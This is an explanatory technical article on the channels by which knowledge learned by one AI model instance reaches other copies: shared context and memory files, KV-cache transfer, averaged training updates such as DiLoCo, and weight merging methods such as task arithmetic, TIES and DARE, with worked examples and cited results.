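# Channels for Transmitting Learned Knowledge Among AI Instances

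## Where an AI instance keeps what it learns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build these models run many copies of each at once. An *instance* is a running copy with its own conversation or task. When an instance works something out, such as the cause of a software fault, the other copies usually gain nothing unless a channel carries the discovery to them. A *channel* is any route by which something one instance learned changes what another can do. For example, developers can average the numbers inside several networks, train one model on the output of another, or keep files that many instances read. What each channel can carry depends on where the knowledge is first stored.

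### Training a model and running it

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes learning as changing these weights. They start random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully. A language model's first and longest training stage is prediction. The network guesses the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of guesses an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. A copy of the weights saved at any point in training is a *checkpoint*.

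Developers then train the model further. *Fine-tuning* repeats the same kind of adjustment on a narrower set of data, such as good answers to users' questions or one company's code. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. This method requires a way to recognise a right answer, but developers don't have to supply one.

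*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) are a variant that takes fewer computing resources, leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Each layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, and the adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter for that layer holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The developer can attach or remove the adapter without changing W. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that the method works poorly for large changes of skill.

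Running a model, unlike training it, leaves the weights fixed. The computer only calculates which tokens should come next, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and users then work with the frozen version for months until a successor arrives (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). By December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, according to Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem) still described deployed agents as relying on fixed weights that developers update infrequently, if at all. It attributes this to the cost of the training hardware and the new round of evaluation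 and safety checks that each update needs, and to the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new material.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe the standard picture of a frozen model, though they argue that it is becoming less accurate. In this picture, every instance gives the same probabilities over outputs for the same input, regardless of the user or the date. So if two instances of such a model differ in what they can do, the difference must be in their input.

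That input is the *context*, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the files the instance has opened and the output of commands it has run. The *context window* is the context's maximum size, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens. A *session* is the stretch of work within one context window.

The model does not keep the context even from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the standard interface as stateless, meaning that the calling program resends the whole conversation with every request. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation instead, but only for five minutes after the last request.) What looks like memory within a session is therefore a growing transcript that ordinary software gives the model each time.

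### An hour with a failing test suite

A coding agent is an instance connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. A programmer might ask one to find out why the company's test suite, the automatic checks its programmers run before each release, has begun to fail. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one widely used coding agent, gives a typical order of work for such a request: run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those, edit them, and run the suite again. Each result goes into the context and informs the next step.

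Suppose the errors point to a recently upgraded software library, and the agent spends forty minutes on it before ruling it out. It then finds that the failures occur only when two tests run at the same time, because both write to the same record in a test database. It gives each test its own record, and the suite passes. The context now contains the error logs, a dozen source files, the theory about the library, the evidence against it, and the real cause, but the model's weights have not changed.

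Even within a session, an instance can lose some of what it has learned. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, which keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may omit detailed instructions from early in the session.

A colleague starts a second instance on another of the company's programs, whose tests fail for the same reason. It runs on the same weights, so it has the same general skill at finding faults and would probably find this one too, given an hour. But it begins with a fresh context window, so it may well waste the same forty minutes on the library.

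The first session does leave traces. The repaired files are in the company's code repository, so an instance working on the *first* program would inherit the repair, though not necessarily the reason for it. Claude Code also saves every message, command and result of a session, including the diagnosis, to a plain text file on the programmer's machine. The programmer can reopen that session or fork it, which copies its history into a new session. Otherwise, a new session does not load the file.

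### Weights, internal states, and outside text or code

The example involves every place where knowledge can be stored. In their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish *parametric* memory (in the weights), *latent* memory (in the network's internal numerical states) and *token-level* memory (in separate units outside the model that a person or program can read and edit). *AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses nearly the same categories, but has working memory, the context as the network holds it while running, in place of latent memory.

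An AI instance can use knowledge in its weights in every task without looking it up. But a fact in the weights has no separate location where a developer can change it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country's new head of state. To update that one fact, a developer has to retrain the model, edit its weights or patch it with further training, and any of these may disturb other abilities. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for similar reasons, most deployed agents keep their knowledge in external stores that people can inspect.

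Internal states are the least familiar of the three. As a model reads its context, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To produce the next token, the network compares a third list, the *query*, with all the keys so far and averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match best. Software stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is far larger than the text it was computed from. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each token adds 14,336 numbers.

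The cache is normally short-lived. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's servers delete it after five minutes without use, or after an hour without use at a higher price. A later request can reuse the cache only if it begins with exactly the same text.

One instance can pass its cache to another if both are copies of the same model. In the experiments in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), a second agent loads selected parts of the first agent's cache and continues from there. On FanOutQA, a test that requires collecting facts from several documents, this raised accuracy by 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points over agents that exchanged text.

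Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, give reasons for caution about sharing caches. They let one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B read a passage that contained the answer to a question, while a second copy read the passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions on its own, compared with 66.5% when it was given the full passage. With access to the first copy's cache alongside its own, and a little training, it did as well as when it read the full passage. But accuracy fell to zero when they overwrote its cache, even with keys that came from the same model and closely resembled the right ones. This is apparently because attention depends on which key matches best, and small errors change the ranking. Sharing between different model families failed throughout. They also cite a controlled study in which agents communicated as well through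 internal states as through text, but never better, so the gains on FanOutQA may not hold generally. They write that agents in deployed systems still exchange only text.

Outside text and code include notes, documents, databases and the programs themselves. In the example, the programmer could add a line to the project's instruction file, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. The agent could also record the lesson in its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. A script that checks for tests with shared records would also preserve the discovery, and it would work even if no later instance understood why. Several instances can also read and write a shared memory. But outside knowledge has no effect until it enters a context, so someone or something has to load the right note at the right moment.

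### Five measures of a channel

Channels differ so much in mechanism that comparing them takes a common set of measures.

*Capacity* is how much a channel can carry at once. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes, whichever comes first. That is enough space to hold the diagnosis of the shared record many times over, but almost certainly too little for the full record of the hour that produced it.

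*Lag* is the time between one instance's discovery and its availability to others. A note can be ready within moments of a session's end, while a discovery that must wait for the next version of a large model may take months. Other weight updates are much more frequent. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day.

*Fidelity* is how much of the original skill or fact survives transmission. Deng and colleagues place each result between a floor and a ceiling, which suggests a general formula. If an instance scores *f* without the channel, *c* with full access to the source and *a* through the channel, then fidelity is (*a* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). With their floor of 18% and ceiling of 66.5%, a channel that brought the receiver to 42% would have a fidelity of about one half. Fidelity also depends on the task. One sentence about two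 tests and a database record probably preserves nearly all that a colleague's agent needs, but a knack for telling which error messages are misleading would lose more in transmission.

*Reach* is the number of instances that benefit. The transcript on the first programmer's disk reaches no other instance until someone opens it, while the project's instruction file reaches every session in that project. Spark, a shared memory service built by Tablan and colleagues' employer, makes each entry available to every agent connected to the same store, including agents that serve different users or run on different models. New weights have the greatest reach, since a single set may serve millions of people.

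*Selectivity* is whether a channel filters out errors. The agent in the example held a plausible but wrong theory for forty minutes, and a channel that passed on everything immediately would have spread it. In the experiments of Tablan and colleagues, the agent wrote its lesson to Spark only after the task, once it knew whether it had succeeded, and a quality check could still reject the entry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if a mistake does get through, anyone in charge of a store can delete a bad document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

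These measures apply to a single discovery passing from one instance to others, but a developer may run many instances, each making its own discoveries. Does their combined knowledge grow in proportion to their number, or do the limits on learning after deployment keep it well below that?

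## Copying weights and averaging updates across copies

Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI systems can pool knowledge far faster than people can. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture, Hinton describes thousands of identical digital agents that study thousands of different datasets and then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. Brains can't do this because each is wired differently, so one brain's connection strengths would be useless to another. People have to put what they know into words for others to learn from.

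Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", he says in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital copies as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

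Developers can copy a model's weights or average the weights of several copies, but only averaging combines what the copies have learned separately. To copy a model, a developer duplicates the file that holds its weights. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can move in under three minutes. The new copy has everything the original learned in training. But suppose that one copy has since trained on chemistry papers and another on case law. If the developer writes the first file over the second, what the second copy learned about law is lost. Averaging the two sets of weights is the simplest operation that can keep some of what each copy learned.

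### Averaging at every step

Developers of large models already average on a huge scale, in *data-parallel training*. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the weights, and each copy reads a different portion of the next batch of text. It then calculates a *gradient*, a list with one number for every weight, which gives the rate at which the prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. The machines average the lists from all M copies, and every copy makes the same adjustment. In the simplest version, with *w* for the weights and *g* for the gradients, the rule is:

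w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average error, so apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. The copies begin every step with identical weights, and what each one learns from its portion of the text reaches all the others before the next step.

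Averaging updates requires every copy to send a number for every weight at every step, and the faster copies must wait for the slowest.

Averaging also dilutes what any single copy learns. If a fact appears in the text of only one copy out of 10,000, that copy's gradient makes up one ten-thousandth of the average, and the fact will barely move the weights unless it turns up again. A false statement that only one copy reads has equally little effect, so averaging favours whatever many copies encounter, true or not. It is worst at transmitting a discovery made once by one copy, such as the diagnosis of the failing test suite.

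### Averaging less often

Copies that average less often send fewer messages. In *federated averaging*, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each device trains its own copy for a while on its own data and sends back the resulting weights. A server combines them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

w_k stands for the weights from device k, n_k for the number of examples on that device, and n for the total. If a weight ends up at 0.8 on a phone with 300 examples and at 0.4 on a phone with 100, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Google announced in 2017 that it was testing the method in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. The phones trained a small model for the keyboard's suggestions while idle and charging, and sent in weight changes rather than the users' data.

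This works less well when the devices' data differ. Suppose a model has a single weight w. The error on copy A's data is 9w², lowest at w = 0, and the error on copy B's data is (w − 10)², lowest at w = 10. The total error is lowest at w = 1, close to A's minimum because A's error rises much more steeply. Copies that average their gradients at every step will settle there. But if each copy trains alone until it stops improving, A ends at 0 and B at 10. Their average is 5, where the total error is 250 instead of 90. Researchers call this divergence *drift*, and more local steps between averages allow more of it.

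*DiLoCo* (for "distributed low-communication") adapts the idea to language models. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Each copy, or *learner*, takes H training steps on its own, where H is usually between a few dozen and a few hundred. It then subtracts its new weights, θ_m, from the ones that all the learners started with, θ_old, and the machines average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

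Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the plain average of the learners' weights. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second, *outer* optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the learners keep moving in the same direction, the outer steps in that direction therefore grow larger. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

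Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way is as good as one trained with data parallelism. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot of 550 million weights with eight learners and H = 100, which cut communication about a hundredfold. The first stage of training ran smoothly. But after further training on conversations and test-like questions, the model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The data-parallel version scored 33.0%. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages didn't fix the problem.

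Acker and colleagues blame drift, suggesting that the learners' internal representations moved apart and became incoherent when averaged, but they did not measure this directly. Their DiLoCo model had also scored lower than the data-parallel one before the later stages began (0.179 against 0.207 on a combined benchmark), so it may have learned less from the same text.

### Learners that don't wait

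The original DiLoCo still made learners wait for one another at each exchange, so a broken chip in one could stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) removed this requirement by letting each learner train at its own pace and exchange weights in the background with a central program called the *syncer*.

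The team divided the weights into 24 fragments. At each step the syncer collects one fragment from the available learners, averages their changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back. The learners train for two more steps in the meantime, then overwrite their copy of the fragment with the new one. The syncer updates each fragment once every 24 steps, so a change in one learner should take at most about 26 training steps to reach the others. Because the learners keep training instead of waiting, they never hold exactly the same weights.

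Averaging can easily go wrong. The syncer can go ahead with a single learner, but it uses any spare time to wait briefly for more. Without that wait, on a mix of faster and slower chips, it mostly took in one learner at a time, and the average score on vision tests fell to 25.7. The score was 37.0 with the brief wait restored and 37.6 when all eight learners waited for one another.

Averaging also shrinks changes that point in different directions. If eight changes are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is only 35% as long as each of them. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, which gave better models as the number of learners grew.

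In the team's main test, eight learners trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, under simulated failures at the rate expected from 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that regroups around failed chips, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Its average scores were nearly equal to those of data-parallel training, at 69.8 against 69.7 on text and 58.6 against 59.4 on vision. In runs without failures, models of up to 9 billion weights also matched data-parallel training.

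The team also repeated the kind of comparison that had given Acker and colleagues poor results. After identical further training, and without simulated failures, the 5-billion-weight DiLoCo model scored higher than the data-parallel one on mathematical word problems (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). This is fairly strong evidence that infrequent averaging doesn't ruin a model for later training, at least at this size. The largest models are more than a hundred times bigger. *Covenant-72B* (2026), by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, partly closes this gap in size, using a variant of DiLoCo to train a 72-billion-weight model over the internet.

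In one experiment, adding copies made training faster but didn't get more out of the same amount of text. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team started with four copies of a model with 2 billion weights and added up to twelve more whenever simulated spare chips were available, keeping the total computation fixed. Training took 62% of the original time, modestly short of the theoretical minimum of 50% because of overhead. The text score was essentially unchanged (60.7 against 60.6).

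These results come from favourable conditions. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how learners can keep training while their updates are in transit, assumes in its mathematical analysis that all learners draw their data from the same distribution. Pretraining comes close to this because developers can shuffle the text before dividing it up. But instances working in different companies would see different data. One might see only tax law and another only video-game code, so their separate training could pull their weights apart, as in the example with one weight.

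### How much new information a two-terabyte message carries

A message between machines can be far larger than the new information in it, which Hinton's comparison of message size with the information in a sentence doesn't account for. In the data-parallel run of Acker and colleagues, each of eight processors read 65,536 tokens per step. Each processor's gradient had 550 million numbers, or 1.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while the text it read would fit into about 130 kilobytes. Since all copies start the step with the same weights, any of them could calculate that gradient from the text, so the gradient can't contain more new information than the text does. Sharing the gradient is useful because it spares the other copies from processing the text, which is the part that takes the most computation.

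Developers can therefore leave most of the changes out of each message. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SparseLoCo, in which the learners average only once every 50 steps and send the 32 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each learner adds the unsent changes to a running total and sends them once they have grown large enough. This takes 1/6,400 of the traffic of sending everything at every step, not counting the labels that tell the receiver where each value belongs. The paper describes SparseLoCo as performing as well as data-parallel training, though its experiments only go up to a billion weights.

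A 16-bit weight holds much less than 16 bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised, and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight. At those rates, a trillion weights can hold between 250 and 450 gigabytes, accumulated over all of training rather than in one exchange.

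Reinforcement learning supplies much less. Suppose that each episode (one attempt at a task) ends in a pass or a fail, and that the model passes with probability *p*. The result then provides, on average, this many bits:

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, one bit on average, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens before producing this one signal, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token.

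*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that rents out fine-tuning tools, tests this argument. The company's researchers trained a model of 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which a very small adapter should have room for. Training the smallest possible low-rank adapter, which adds about 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took in at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes, less than a megabyte.

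*TinyLoRA*, from Meta's research laboratory, is an extreme example of a small update. A model of about 7 billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics in earlier training, so the update presumably brought out existing abilities rather than teaching it arithmetic. Still, 26 bytes (16 bits per number) were enough to transmit the improvement to any other copy of the model.

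Suppose that 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model each complete 1,000 episodes. Each copy's rewards contribute at most 1,000 bits, which is ten sentences by Hinton's measure. The rewards from all the copies add up to at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A full set of weights is 1.6 million times as large.

Those few bits may be very useful. If the copies needed months of computing to find a strategy that works, an update that gives it to every copy saves each one from having to find it separately. But the trillion-bit figure is the capacity of the connection, and 10,000 copies that learn only from rewards learn far fewer bits than that.

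Text can supply more information than rewards because it may explain what went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem and is told only that this is wrong, not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a slip in the arithmetic. An error log, by contrast, may identify the faulty line. The files a model opened and the output of the commands it ran contain new information about the world, but the words it produced do not, since they came from its weights and random sampling.

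*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the information in training text at about 3 bits per token, which roughly agrees with Hinton's figure of a hundred bits for a longish sentence. If each of the 10 million episodes includes 10,000 tokens that the model did not write, those tokens contain at most roughly 300 billion bits, or 37.5 gigabytes, which is 30,000 times as much as the rewards provide. The useful amount would be far smaller, because many copies would read the same files, and logs are full of timestamps and identifiers that are unpredictable and not worth remembering. Standard reinforcement learning also doesn't train the model to predict what it reads during an attempt, so most of this information would never enter the weights.

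Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for pretraining, where thousands of chips read different text and pool the results. It gives a much weaker estimate of how fast working copies could pool their discoveries.

### Why deployed instances have nothing to average

All these methods run during training, when the machines calculate gradients. A deployed instance doesn't calculate gradients, so learning from an exchange with a user would require a second pass through the network to calculate them, and memory to store them and the optimiser's records. Thinking Machines estimates that training all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it.

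Adapters lower this barrier considerably, since training one takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. But someone would still have to decide which of the instances' actions were worth learning from and get permission to train on customers' material. Instances trained separately on different customers' work would also be prone to drift. A developer could merge their weights afterwards, but merging is a one-off operation and has its own problems.

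Deployed instances of a model usually receive no such training, so they all keep identical weights. Averaging the weights of 10,000 of them would produce the same weights.

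## Merging models that were trained separately

Suppose a developer trains copies of a model separately, one on tax law and another on video-game code, and then wants one model with both skills. *Merging* combines their weights by arithmetic after training. It requires no further training and no access to the original data, which may belong to different customers. But unlike the averaging in DiLoCo, merging happens only once, after the copies have drifted apart throughout training.

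### Adding up changes

Call the base model's weights θ₀ and the weights of copy i after fine-tuning θ_i. The difference between them is the copy's *task vector*, a term that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*:

τ_i = θ_i − θ₀

To merge the copies, the developer adds their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ, and adds the result to the base:

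θ = θ₀ + λ · Σ τ_i

With two copies, λ = ½ gives the plain average of their weights, and λ = 1 applies every change in full. Here is a model with three weights:

| | Base | Change in copy A | Change in copy B | Merged, λ = ½ | Merged, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Second weight | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Third weight | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

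Both copies changed the first weight by the same amount, so averaging keeps that change. They changed the second weight in opposite directions, so the average keeps only a third of A's change and reverses B's. Only B changed the third weight, and averaging halves that change. Setting λ to 1 restores it in full, but moves the first weight twice as far as either copy did. No value of λ suits all three weights, so developers usually try several and keep the one that performs best in tests.

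### Why a shared starting point matters

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures in different random orders, then measured the error at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The *error barrier* is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its ends.

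When the copies separated at the start of training, networks with weights between theirs did no better than random guessing in all but the smallest network, even though both copies started with identical weights. When they separated later, after 3% of training for one small network and 20% for a larger one, this rise in error almost disappeared. Early training seems to determine which region of low error a network ends up in, and copies that separate afterwards stay in that region. Fine-tuned copies of a language model share all of their pretraining, which is why averaging them often works.

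Unrelated networks are also hard to merge because they may store the same function with their units in a different order. Suppose the first unit of a layer responds to wheels and the second to ears in one network, and the order is reversed in another. The two networks may behave identically, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond weakly to both wheels and ears. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings.

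Ainsworth and colleagues therefore reordered one network's units to match the other's before averaging. This removed the barrier between two independently trained networks on a set of small images, but only reduced it on ImageNet, a much larger set. *Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that these results relied on networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks that no reordering can connect.

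Copies of one base model keep their units in the same order, so they don't need this step. But if a developer pretrains a new base model from scratch, task vectors from the old one will probably be useless to it. Merging is therefore limited to models that descend from the same checkpoint.

### Model soups, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Developers often fine-tune many versions of a model with different settings and keep only the best. Averaging the answers of all the versions would use the rest too, but running them all takes many times the compute. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights instead. The average of 72 versions of CLIP, an OpenAI image model, scored 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single version at 80.38%. A *greedy soup* scored 81.03%. It adds versions to the average one at a time, starting with the best, and keeps each only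 if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall. All the versions had learned the same task, so the gain presumably came from cancelling their individual errors rather than from pooling different knowledge.

Task arithmetic extended the idea to models with different skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

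In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) attributed the losses to two kinds of interference: opposite changes cancel out, and small changes that one model doesn't need dilute those that another does. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
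3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

If the first step kept every change in the example above, TIES would move the three weights by +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2. It would keep all of B's change to the third weight but discard B's change to the second. On a set of language tasks with T5-large, an older model from Google, TIES scored 76.9, compared with 59.6 for plain averaging and 73.3 for task arithmetic. A single model trained on all the tasks together still did much better, scoring 88.1.

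*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which reduces interference by randomly removing changes from each task vector. DARE sets a fraction p of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its size, so the combined effect of many changes stays about the same. Two task vectors treated this way overlap in only about 1% of the weights. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of skill.

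DARE worked because fine-tuning had usually changed the weights by less than 0.002. When developers had continued pretraining on new text, the changes reached about 0.03 and the method failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, easy merges mostly combine skills already latent in every copy, and the larger changes that come with new knowledge are harder to combine.

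### Where merging breaks down

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on four newer language models of 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they used twelve fine-tuned versions that other people had published. These versions had overlapping or conflicting purposes, as separately trained copies in real companies would. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best single version, generally by less than 1%. TIES scored close to the base model, though the λ of 0.1 they chose for it would by itself keep the weights close to the base model's.

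In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) found much worse cases. They merged the mathematics and coding specialists of Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Averaging the specialists' changes from the base model produced a model that scored 22.0%. It was also worse at programming than either specialist.

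Lee and colleagues measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes at each weight. In the three-weight example, this is 0 for the first weight, 0.04 for the second and 0.01 for the third. They used this variance and the size of λ to calculate a risk score for 22 merges, seven of which did serious damage. The score flagged five of the seven and none of the harmless ones. Judged by the amount of sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, the harmful merges looked safer than the harmless ones.

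The researchers also trained one copy of a model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. The risk score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Training at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but it also raised the pair's risk score above the danger threshold, and averaging the copies then did serious damage. Copies therefore become riskier to combine as they learn more separately.

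Lee and colleagues propose a repair, PRISM, that shrinks the averaged changes wherever interference is high. It brought the Qwen merge back to 81.4% on GSM8K, preventing the collapse. But it did not preserve all that the mathematics specialist had learned: on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with the specialist's 53.6%.

Another approach is to prepare the copies before merging. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) trains each specialist to keep its predictions on its own task while matching the base model's predictions on the others' tasks. The method improved merging in tests on image models and on the Llama and Gemma language models, but it requires sample inputs from every task, which companies may be unwilling to share.

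Developers use merging in released models, often in a milder form that doesn't combine specialists. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the released base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints from a single training run, which span only about 8 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's developers tried similar averages but kept an unmerged checkpoint as their main version. The AI company Cohere did merge specialists for its Command A model. Hitit and colleagues cite Cohere's work as evidence that merged models can keep much of each specialist's performance but don't surpass it.

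### What each additional specialist contributes

The largest test of how merging scales is *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026). They trained nine specialists from each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 model, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Five specialized in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They then merged different subsets of these specialists with four methods (averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE), producing 10,866 models.

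To score a merged model, they used its *cross-entropy loss* on text it had not seen. This is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For a model with N billion weights and k specialists chosen at random, the average loss closely followed this formula:

L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞(N) is the floor that the loss approaches as the number of specialists k grows, A(N) sets how much adding specialists can lower the loss, and b is a small correction. The floor falls as model size N increases, following L∞(N) = L* + B · N^(−β). For biology with plain averaging, the fitted values are L* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A = 0.159 and b = 0.023. The predicted loss for a model with 7 billion weights is then 1.095 with one randomly chosen specialist, 0.957 with all nine, and only slightly lower, 0.939, with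 an unlimited number.

The first few specialists provide most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that merging five gave about 85% of the improvement they measured with nine, and merging six gave 90%. With that many specialists, the choice of merging method mattered little. Model size mattered more. With nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights.

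The paper also proves why the gain should fall off as 1/k when all specialists have equal weight. Each task vector is the sum of μ, the average over all specialists, and a deviation of its own. Averaging k task vectors leaves μ unchanged, but the deviations partly cancel, and the variance of their average is 1/k of the variance of one. Near a minimum the loss curves upward like a bowl, so a random displacement raises it in proportion to the *square* of the displacement, which also falls as 1/k. For plain averaging,

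A = ½ · Tr(HΣ)

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, Σ describes how much the task vectors vary in it, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product. The floor depends on μ but not on the deviations.

This makes merging a poor way to pool rare discoveries, because whatever only one specialist learned is mostly in its deviation. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the average score across many benchmarks rose from 0.411 to 0.469 as the number of merged specialists rose from one to five. But on GSM8K, the merge of all five scored 67.9%, while the best specialist alone scored 83.5%. The average improved largely because a single specialist does poorly outside its own field.

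Nobody in these studies merged thousands of models. Wang and colleagues' largest pool had 16 specialists, and the loss was still falling at that size. It fell by 0.025 between 10 and 16 specialists, about twice the drop on a pure 1/k curve through the first and last points, so the loss may level off later than five or six models when the pool is more varied.

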